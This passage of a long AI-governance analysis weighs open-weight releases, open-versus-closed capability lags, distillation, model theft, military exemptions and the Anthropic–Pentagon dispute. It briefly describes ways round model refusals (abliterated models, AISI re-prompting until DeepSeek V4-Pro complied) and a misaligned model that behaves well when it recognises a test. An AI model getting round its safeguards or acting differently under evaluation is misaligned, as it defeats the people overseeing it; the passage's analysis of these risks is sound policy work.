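| Alibaba | Yes, for Qwen3-Max if offered in the EU | Qwen3-Max falls short of the line | Not signed |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro falls just short of the line | V4-Pro falls far short of the line | Not signed |
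| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 falls short of the line, Kimi K3 may not | Kimi K2.5 falls far short of the line, Kimi K3 is uncertain | Not signed |

The American rules therefore fit the view that correcting the leaders is enough, as long as the leaders are American. They cover all three companies that have ever topped the index but not Moonshot, which ranked third in September. Moonshot and the other Chinese developers are subject to China's AI rules, but the Chinese government may not share American or European views about which dangers matter most.

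Lowering the thresholds would do little to close this gap. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would cover every Chinese model with a compute estimate given earlier, but it would also cover many harmless models, and California would still struggle to enforce its law against developers in China. The EU has more leverage because companies that sell their models want access to its market. It has much less leverage over a developer that releases its weights for free.

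## Open-weight models and how long a lead lasts

A developer that sells access to a model can still withdraw it. In June 2026 an American export order required Anthropic to stop offering Claude Fable 5 to foreign nationals. Anthropic found it hard to check nationality in real time, and eventually all users, including Americans, lost access, according to the Japanese news site @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差 Mozillaレポートが明かす「オープンモデル」の現在地* (2026). Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, treats this as a reason to prefer open-weight models because nobody can switch them off remotely, but that also applies to models that turn out to be dangerous.

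The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, lists what a developer gives up by publishing a model's weights. A developer that keeps the weights private can monitor how people use the model, block dangerous requests, ban users, and repair its safeguards when somebody finds a way around them. Once the weights are public, people can share copies and run them on private systems where nobody else sees what they ask. The developer can publish a safer version but can't make anyone switch to it.

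The remaining safeguards are those trained into the model itself, mainly a tendency to refuse harmful requests. People who have the weights can often remove this tendency easily, and some publish "abliterated" models, altered to stop refusing. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Catherine Flick of the University of Staffordshire explains that these models are no more capable than the originals but answer questions that the originals would decline. Sometimes people can misuse a model without altering it. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, and AISI got around this by asking again a few times.

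A single developer that publishes its weights can therefore undo the restraint of every other developer with equally capable models. Suppose seven developers have models that could help with some attack, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of publishing its weights within a year. The chance that at least one publishes is 52 percent. If six promise never to publish and keep their word, the chance falls to 10 percent. If the seventh publishes anyway, the six promises will only have delayed the release of such a model.

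Companies with stronger models can still withhold the stronger capabilities. The effect of an open-weight release depends on how far the best open model is behind the best closed one.

### How far behind open models are

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones as a time lag. They find the first closed model that performed about as well as the best open-weight model and count the months between the two releases.

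In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open models were on average about three months, or 7 points, behind on its general capabilities index. In May 2026, it put the average since January at four months, or 8 points. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a personal analysis, used Artificial Analysis's index instead and found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a GPT model released 3.4 months earlier.

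AISI measured hacking ability in two ways. It gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers, called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks to test on. In its unpublished tests of models from January to September 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

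Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates in its September edition that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data on the length of tasks, in human working time, that models complete with a 50% success rate. It estimates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. At the closed-model rate, a 4.4-month lag means that closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months, but fitted trends are too fragile for this to be a reliable forecast for 2027.

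Two later figures are higher. A data note listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag on cyber tasks at six to seven months in October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from Tom's Hardware, suggested that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

| Source and date | What it compares | Lag |
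|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open and closed models, general index | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models, general index | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 and closed models, another general index | 3.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open and closed models, length of task | 4.4 months |
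| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Tom's Hardware, November 2026 | Chinese and Western models, projection | Up to 9 months |

The nine-month figure is the least reliable. Tom's Hardware gives no method for it, and the figure applies only if American companies stop Chinese developers from learning from their models' outputs. The article also presents a gap of six to seven months as a measure of general intelligence, but that figure appears to be Epoch AI's result for cyber tasks. The article's best evidence is that the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index when the leading Claude model scored 65. In September, Mozilla had found the best open model only three points behind. Artificial Analysis has changed its tests since then, which accounts for some of the apparent widening.

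However, a nine-month gap would have precedent. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

Most of the other differences come from what the researchers chose to compare. The lag in hacking can differ from the lag in answering science questions, because they are different skills. Timing matters too, because the lag grows while the closed companies release new models and shrinks when a strong open one appears. Even for one model on one index, the estimate depends on which closed model it is compared with. In Epoch AI's May data, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6. That was below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), released five months before it, and above GPT-5 (150), released more than eight months before it, so its lag was somewhere between five and eight months.

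### Dangerous capability may have a different lag

A benchmark score averages many tasks, so it can hide a model's failure at a difficult step that an attack may depend on. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32 percent overall, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24 percent, but it never reached the final and most dangerous stage, where an attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. The best closed models reached that stage on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

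Results from the simulated network in the same assessment suggest the opposite worry. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. If each attempt independently has a 10 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 65 percent in ten attempts and about 90 percent in 22. At the $46 that AISI estimates for one run with GLM-5.2, 22 attempts would cost about $1,000. Real networks, unlike the simulated one, have defenders who may notice the first failed attempt.

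By October, open models could do some practical damage of the kind Kimi K3 had failed to do. Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn public security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. The task is easier than finding an unknown flaw, because the fix shows where the flaw is.

The published lags show how old the abilities of today's best open model are. AISI warns that they don't predict when open models will match the large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Counting from release dates can also understate the lead, since a company may have used a model internally for months before anyone outside could. Other errors can overstate the lead. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them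 slightly, and people can go on improving a published model for years. AISI also tested only hacking, so its figures don't show how soon open models could help someone make a pathogen.

A lag measured in months does little by itself to lower long-run risk. In the invented example with independent failures and no containment, a six-month lag for the twenty followers would lower the ten-year risk only from 39.7 to 38.4 percent.

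### Cheaper training

Followers can catch up by training more efficiently, by learning from a rival's model, or by stealing one. Anyone can take the first route, because better methods and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If that compute falls by a factor of r each year, a hundredfold reduction takes log 100 / log r years. The table shows this time for three assumed values of r.

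| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to fall tenfold | Time to fall a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 60 times | 7 months | 1.1 years |

If the compute needed to train a model fell a hundredfold, developers with far fewer chips could build it. At the speed assumed earlier, a thousand H100 chips would take more than five years to match GPT-5's estimated training compute, but 19 days to match a hundredth of it.

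The evidence doesn't show which rate is right. Price is one indirect measure. According to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, Mozilla found that running a model as good as GPT-4 cost about $20 per million tokens (small units of text) three years ago and costs about $0.40 now. The price therefore fell by a factor of about 3.7 a year, close to the slowest rate in the table. But this is the price of running a model, not training one, and it also reflects better chips and thinner profit margins.

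Comparing individual models can suggest a far faster fall in the compute needed. In Epoch AI's data, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 scored about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three months earlier, with roughly an eighth of the estimated training compute. At that pace, the compute needed would fall several thousandfold a year, which is absurd. DeepSeek may already have been the more efficient company in February, and it may have learned from other companies' models. Any estimate depends on whether such borrowing counts. Someone studying new training methods would exclude it, but a regulator who wants to know when a follower will reach a dangerous level should include it.

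Cheaper training doesn't necessarily bring followers closer to the leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that if everyone benefits equally from a new method, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute still has a tenth afterwards. Followers do copy quickly. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months. But the leaders can copy too, especially from open models, and they have more compute for experiments.

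### Learning from a rival's model, or stealing it

In distillation, a developer collects many answers from a stronger model and trains its own model on them. This helps followers more than leaders, since leaders have no stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI guesses that distillation could make up for a good part of a tenfold disadvantage in compute, but probably not all of it.

DeepSeek's own distilled models kept most of R1's performance on easier mathematics problems but lost more on harder ones. The original R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, scored 97 percent on a set of mathematics problems and 80 percent on a harder competition. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 94 and 73 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 84 and 29 percent. Distilled models may also do better on the tests their makers had in mind than on other tasks.

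Distillation doesn't need much data. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of training on Claude's outputs. The blogger ignacyr describes a similar accusation from the head of the White House science office, who claimed that Moonshot had distilled Kimi K3 from Claude Fable 5 but offered no public proof. Moonshot replied that the two models were released only 37 days apart, which was too little time to train such a model. This is a convincing argument that Moonshot didn't use Fable 5's answers throughout the training, but it doesn't rule out using them in a late stage or using earlier Claude models.

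A leading developer can make distillation harder by hiding the model's written reasoning, detecting customers who collect answers in bulk, or giving the model only to selected customers. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic described stronger defences in October and that DeepSeek is now having difficulty with such measures. Outsiders can't distil a model that its developer never offers them, but developers that want to sell their best models widely have to accept some distillation.

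Someone who steals a model doesn't have to train one. Kimi K3's files come to about 1.56 terabytes. If a closed model were the same size, a thief with access to it and a connection of one gigabit per second could copy it in about three and a half hours. The thief would immediately have the model's full capability, perhaps before its public release, and could remove its refusals just as with an open model. If the thief kept the copy secret, this would add one uncorrected actor. Publishing it would add everyone with suitable hardware. The measured lags don't account for theft, because a thief is unlikely to submit the model for testing.

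### Should governments restrict open weights?

Defenders of open release point out that most people who download a large model can't run it. Mozilla recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*. On Mozilla's chart, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below.

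Hardware limits keep a lone amateur from running the strongest models on a home computer, but only for a while. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the performance of frontier models within a year. People can also rent machines or pay a hosting company for each request. At list prices, an attempt on AISI's simulated network cost an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although that model didn't get far. A hosting company could watch for misuse, but a criminal group or a government with its own chips doesn't need one.

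Another argument for openness is that defenders need it. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial American models. Hall reports in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that safety restrictions prevented those models from examining some of the malicious code, so Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model. Academics who study attacks struggle to get special access to closed models, and some of AISI's safety research requires access to model weights.

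Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, who opposes publishing dangerous capabilities, calls this overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can. The Hugging Face case supports giving defenders models that don't refuse legitimate work. A closed developer could provide much of this access by checking defenders' identities, without giving the same model to the gang. But defenders would still depend on a company that might refuse them or have to cut everyone off, as Anthropic did in June.

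Some people argue that only the added risk should count, and that publishing or withholding a model changes little if comparable models are already available. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, applied this reasoning to Anthropic's decision to give Mythos only to selected organisations. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, similarly told Hall that restricting American developers probably wouldn't stop malicious people elsewhere from getting comparable models.

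The principle is sound, but Uren applied it too early. He was writing in June, and a month later the strongest open model tested still couldn't complete any of the 41 Chrome attacks, so keeping the best closed models private still withheld capabilities that open models lacked. The principle also makes the first release at each new level much more important than later ones. And if each release is only slightly better than the last, every publisher can truthfully say that it added little, even though the releases together add a lot over two years.

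Critics also suspect the motives of the companies that warn about open models. OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned American policymakers about Chinese open models, which are cheaper than their own. Kristy Loke, who researches AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that it was "very suspicious timing" to call for a slowdown just as these competitors were gaining ground, though she also thinks the companies' safety concerns are real. In August, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, had open weights, seven of them Chinese. Closed providers have more to protect than these figures suggest, since they took 96 percent of the revenue there between May and September 2025.

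A commercial motive doesn't make a warning false. AISI and CAISI, which sell no models, also found that Kimi K3's safeguards failed to stop it from attempting attacks. Mozilla and Hugging Face have interests on the other side, and Mozilla's technology chief has called its report partly advocacy. The commercial motive is more relevant to who should write the rules than to whether the warning is true. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warns against letting the leading companies form a "safety cartel" that decides both what is dangerous and who may compete.

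### Safeguards that survive modification

A developer that wants to publish a safer model can try to remove dangerous material, such as work on making pathogens more infectious, from the data before training. Removing the model's refusals would then achieve little, because the model would never have learned the material. Someone who wanted to misuse the model would have to find the material and train the model on it, or supply it with each question. The protection is therefore strongest when the material is scarce and hard for a non-expert to recognise.

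Filtering suits biology better than hacking, because finding a software flaw takes the same skill whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it. A developer that removed this skill would have a much worse programming model to offer. AISI judges that no current approach guarantees safety, although several together could meaningfully reduce the risk. Isolating an AI agent from sensitive files, another common precaution, protects a careful user from accidents but does not stop a user who wants to cause harm.

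These methods also have to reach every publisher at the relevant level. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) therefore argues that the United States should develop such safeguards and share them with China, as it shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. Competing publishers may still skip a filter that makes their models less useful.

### American and Chinese policy

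Neither government prohibits open release. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The Next Web notes that the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing new models' cyber risks covers certain closed frontier models and reportedly leaves out open ones. The Department of Energy promotes American open-weight models through its Genesis Open Models Initiative.

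Hedlin opposes a ban because most of the capable open models are Chinese, so people around the world would go on downloading them. He wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety, and to give those models preference in some of its purchasing. He also suggests that closed companies sell American open developers the right to distil their models. He thinks China would take American proposals on open weights more seriously if they also restricted strong American models. But the plan would also lead more companies to release frontier models that nobody can recall if they turn out to be flawed, so it depends heavily on the safety standards attached to the money.

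@IT reports, citing Mozilla, that the Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 and its five-year plan of March 2026 both support the spread of open-source AI. Chinese companies have been less consistent. Alibaba has kept the weights of its larger Qwen 4 model private, while Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

Mark Witzke, who studies technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) that as open models come close to posing the same cyber and biological risks as Mythos, China may decide that they are too dangerous to release, especially with open weights. Such a decision would cover Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai at once, which no American law can do, but it would not recall models they had already published.

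## Military and intelligence programmes outside civilian rules

Even if China forbade its companies to publish the weights of dangerous models, its armed forces could still use those models. Most Western AI laws leave a similar gap because they exempt defence and national security. Correcting every dangerous actor would therefore require another way to reach armies and intelligence agencies. The argument that correcting the leading companies is enough depends on showing that their safety work also makes the military versions of their models safer.

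### What civilian laws exclude

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion covers companies as well as public bodies, so a contractor building a targeting system for a defence ministry doesn't have to follow the Act.

The word "exclusively" matters when civilian and military customers share a model. A company that sells the same system to hospitals and an army must make it comply with the Act because it is on the civilian market, but the army's use is exempt. DATUREX's *Recital 24*, a copy of the Act's official explanation, confirms that this exemption applies whether or not the army modifies the system. The army may therefore get the safeguards built for hospitals, but no regulator can use the Act to check what it does with them. If the company makes a separate version and offers it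 only to a ministry, that version would probably be exempt from the Act altogether.

The AI Act covers police work, which counts as public security, but not intelligence work, which counts as national security. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* notes that public security and national security are difficult to tell apart.

The Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights (2024) has separate exclusions for national security and national defence. Under Article 3(2), a state "shall not be required to apply" the treaty to activities that protect its national security, provided that they respect international law and democratic institutions. Article 3(4) excludes national defence without that condition. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the national security exclusion a "blanket exemption". The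 condition makes the exclusion formally narrower than that, but a state that uses it doesn't appear to have to report those activities to the other members.

California's SB 53 leaves any "lawful activity of the federal government" out of its definition of catastrophic risk. A developer that sells to the Pentagon must still publish a safety plan, but the plan need not cover what the Pentagon lawfully does with the model. The White House budget office's 2025 rules for federal agencies exclude national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, military command and weapons.

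### Buying, adapting or training a model

A ministry can buy an ordinary commercial model, adapt one for classified work, or train its own. If it buys the ordinary model, the developer keeps much of the control it has over other customers. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Anthropic could also have tightened a safeguard or cut off access.

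A developer loses most of this control when it supplies a model for classified use. Since March 2025 the US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, has used Claude Gov, models Anthropic makes for national security users. Once Anthropic has delivered a model, it can't see the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Ordinary Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes block it, whereas Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't read.

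If Anthropic found a dangerous flaw in Claude Gov, it could warn the department and offer a replacement, but only the department could take the flawed model out of use. For the developer, this is much like giving the weights to a single customer.

| | Who can see how people use the model | Who can withdraw it | Whether civilian safety work carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry buys a commercial model | Developer and ministry | Developer or ministry | Yes |
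| Ministry uses an adapted model in a classified setting | Ministry | Ministry | Partly, through the original training |
| Ministry trains its own model | Ministry | Ministry | Only if the ministry adopts it |

The American programme is the best documented, largely because Anthropic sued. The Pentagon began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems. The National Security Agency has reportedly deployed Anthropic's Mythos. The government has not published the results of its classified tests or said whether any of these models has misbehaved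 in use.

Much less is public about China. Army procurement notices from 2025 mention DeepSeek's models. In 2024, researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army described ChatBIT, a military question-answering tool built by adapting Meta's open-weight Llama model. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta had no means of stopping them. China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public, so they don't apply to a model that the army keeps for itself. The army keeps secret how widely it uses such models and how it tests them.

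France both buys AI and builds its own capacity. Its armed forces ministry has an agreement to use Mistral's models on French-controlled infrastructure, and its defence AI agency has acquired a classified supercomputer. The EU AI Act excludes the ministry's military use but still applies to Mistral's public models.

No armed force has announced training a model near the frontier from scratch. Armed forces train smaller, specialised models, for example to recognise objects in satellite images. A secret programme to train something larger is possible, but it would need so much hardware that it is unlikely for most countries today.

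### The rules that do apply

Armed forces have their own rules, but these mostly concern weapons rather than AI models in general. The main American one is the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive this review when the military need is urgent. The directive excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, so an AI agent that breaks into computers and copies itself would not need this approval, even though it would resemble Carlsmith's hard case more closely than a drone would.

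Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states, including China and France, to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law. The United States isn't a member but reviews weapons under its own policy. Each state conducts its own reviews and need not publish the results. A general-purpose model that summarises intelligence may not count as a weapon, even if commanders use its summaries to choose targets.

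American policy on military and intelligence uses of AI other than weapons depends heavily on the president and the defence secretary. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework that prohibited some national security uses of AI, such as removing humans from decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and required extra checks on others. A president can replace such a framework without asking Congress. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. In his memorandum's section on responsible AI, he promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism".

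More than 50 states have endorsed a political declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023. It comes unusually close to a rule about correction because it calls for the ability to switch off deployed systems that behave in unintended ways. But it isn't legally binding, and China hasn't endorsed it. The REAIM summits on responsible military AI have also produced voluntary documents. China declined to endorse the one from Seoul in 2024, and neither China nor the United States signed the one from Spain in February 2026.

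| Rule | Binding? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes, on the US department, until it changes the directive | Senior officials in the department |
| Article 36 weapons reviews | Yes, on members of the protocol | Each state checks itself |
| Hegseth's memorandum | Yes, on US officials who write contracts | The department |
| Political declaration | No | Nobody |
| REAIM documents | No | Nobody |

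None of these rules gives outsiders the right to inspect a classified model. Developers can add limits in their contracts, and in 2026 Anthropic and the US defence department fought over whether they should.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In autumn 2025 the department began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its platform for AI tools, and told Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic's terms for the department already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The company agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

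The department didn't want a supplier to have a veto over lawful operations. Emil Michael, its technology chief, said at a December 2025 meeting Anthropic had expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the department on similar grounds. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks a supplier of critical technology creates too much uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

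In February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, or he would declare it a supply chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Within hours OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in an internal memo as "safety theater".

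The department designated Anthropic a risk under two laws, and the courts reached different conclusions about the two designations. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The law before her covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. She pointed out that the threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that Claude was essential to national security. Her ruling did not require the department to buy Claude, since both sides agreed that the department could choose its suppliers.

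On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in this case covers risks from "any person". The majority therefore didn't need to find hostile intent. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on Claude's refusals at one agency and on evidence that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation. It thought the department could reasonably fear a refusal during a military operation. The dissenting judge thought this law required malicious intent too.

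The Washington ruling still stands. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the judges to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, according to Mondaq, contractors have to remove Claude only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

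Michael repeated on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk and said that the department wasn't using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a broader set of restrictions than the two Judge Lin described. But *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described differences within the administration in September, and Judge Lin noted that officials were still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos.

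The department has a good argument that elected governments, rather than companies, should decide how to fight wars. An officer in combat can't wait for a supplier's permission. But "any lawful use" is a weaker limit than it sounds, because the laws written specifically for AI mostly exempt the armed forces. The Constitution, surveillance statutes and the law of war still apply, although much of that law predates such systems. Anthropic also had a technical reason for refusing, since it knew how its models failed and judged them too unreliable to kill people without supervision.

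### Limits on use and safety in training

The dispute suggests that one developer can't do much to restrict how a large government uses AI. Anthropic couldn't see whether the department obeyed the terms, and the department had other suppliers. Such contractual limits follow the weakest-link rule. Suppose the department can choose among four suppliers, each with an independent 80 percent chance of insisting on a particular limit. The chance that all four insist is only 41 percent. Developers might do better together. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, but they signed it in a personal capacity, and their employers could still sell to the department.

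Safety that comes from training is more durable. If the leading companies learned to build models that don't seek power, the Pentagon would benefit whichever company it chose. All four companies whose models it has used or tested for classified work have signed the voluntary White House accord. Correcting the risk at these companies would therefore make the models the American military currently buys safer, even though civilian law doesn't cover how the military uses them.

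The appeals court majority held that the way Anthropic trains Claude could itself constrain military operations. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery. The court found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. A developer that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests may therefore give the government a legal reason to exclude it.

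Leaving military and intelligence programmes outside civilian rules matters more for misuse than for misalignment. Commanders have good reason to want a model that doesn't pursue its own objectives, and the department's fear that a model will stop cooperating in battle is partly a fear of losing control. Military demand for reliability can therefore help prevent loss of control, but it gives little protection against a state that deliberately uses AI to cause mass harm, because an obedient model will also follow orders to do that.

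Testing may help with reliability too. Before the department approves a new Claude model, its staff and outside cloud companies check the model's security, give it realistic prompts, and compare its answers with those of earlier models and people. The delivered model doesn't change afterwards, so the department knows it is using the version it tested. These tests are well suited to finding ordinary mistakes, but would be less useful against a misaligned model that behaved well whenever it recognised a test. Nobody outside the government can judge how thorough the tests are.

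Secrecy also makes it harder for others to learn from failures. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the company disclosed the attack, outside investigators published reports, and other developers could check their own systems for the same problem. News of a similar incident on a classified network might never reach the company that trained the model, let alone its competitors or a rival government.

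War weakens outside checks further. In April 2026 the appeals court refused to suspend Anthropic's designation while it considered the case because, according to Clearinghouse, it didn't want judges to manage the department's AI supply "during an active military conflict". The military reportedly kept using Claude in the Iran war after its talks with Anthropic collapsed, and Hegseth's order allowed six months to replace it. If a government needs that long to remove a model it has called a security risk, it may be slow to remove one with a newly discovered flaw, especially if it believes a rival would carry on.

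Military and intelligence programmes may not always depend on civilian suppliers either. If every closed developer turned a ministry down, it could adapt Kimi K3.1 Pro, much as the ChatBIT researchers adapted Llama. If training keeps getting cheaper, the ministry might eventually train its own model with relatively few chips.

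## What others do when the leaders slow down

When a leading developer slows down, its rivals may slow down too, carry on as before, or rush to take its place. The earlier calculations mostly left this out, because they gave each actor a fixed chance of causing a catastrophe whatever the others did. Economists and philosophers have built models in which the actors respond to each other. These models differ on what number of rivals is most dangerous, but in all of them a company's caution depends partly on what it expects the others to do.

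### When only the winner's caution counts

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a model in which n teams race to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams' precautions don't affect this probability because those teams never finish their AIs.

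Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, the teams don't care which of them succeeds, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing to a successful rival. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut raises the chance of disaster by ε. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

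When μ and the enmity e are both 1, the risk is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. Halving the enmity lowers the risk to zero with two teams and 60 percent with five.

If every team in this race knows every other team's capability, the risk rises to 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. The leading team then chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team, so it takes less care when its lead is smaller. If each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the risk. With μ at 10 and e at 1, the risk falls from 1.3 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five. This is because only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

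The model also shows that a leader's refusal to cut corners reduces the risk only if the follower uses the easier race to be more careful. Suppose e is 1 and two teams with capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 know each other's strength. The leader would normally choose a safety level of 0.3, which gives a 70 percent risk of disaster. If it insists on complete safety instead, the follower can win with any safety level below 0.7. A follower that took no precautions would certainly cause a disaster, but one that believed the leader would stick to complete safety could choose a level just below 0.7, which would cut the risk to about 30 percent.

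All of this assumes that the first AI ends the race. This assumption fits a world where one developer gains a decisive advantage, but it has little bearing on the present one, where several companies release similar models within months of each other.

### When the most reckless player sets the level

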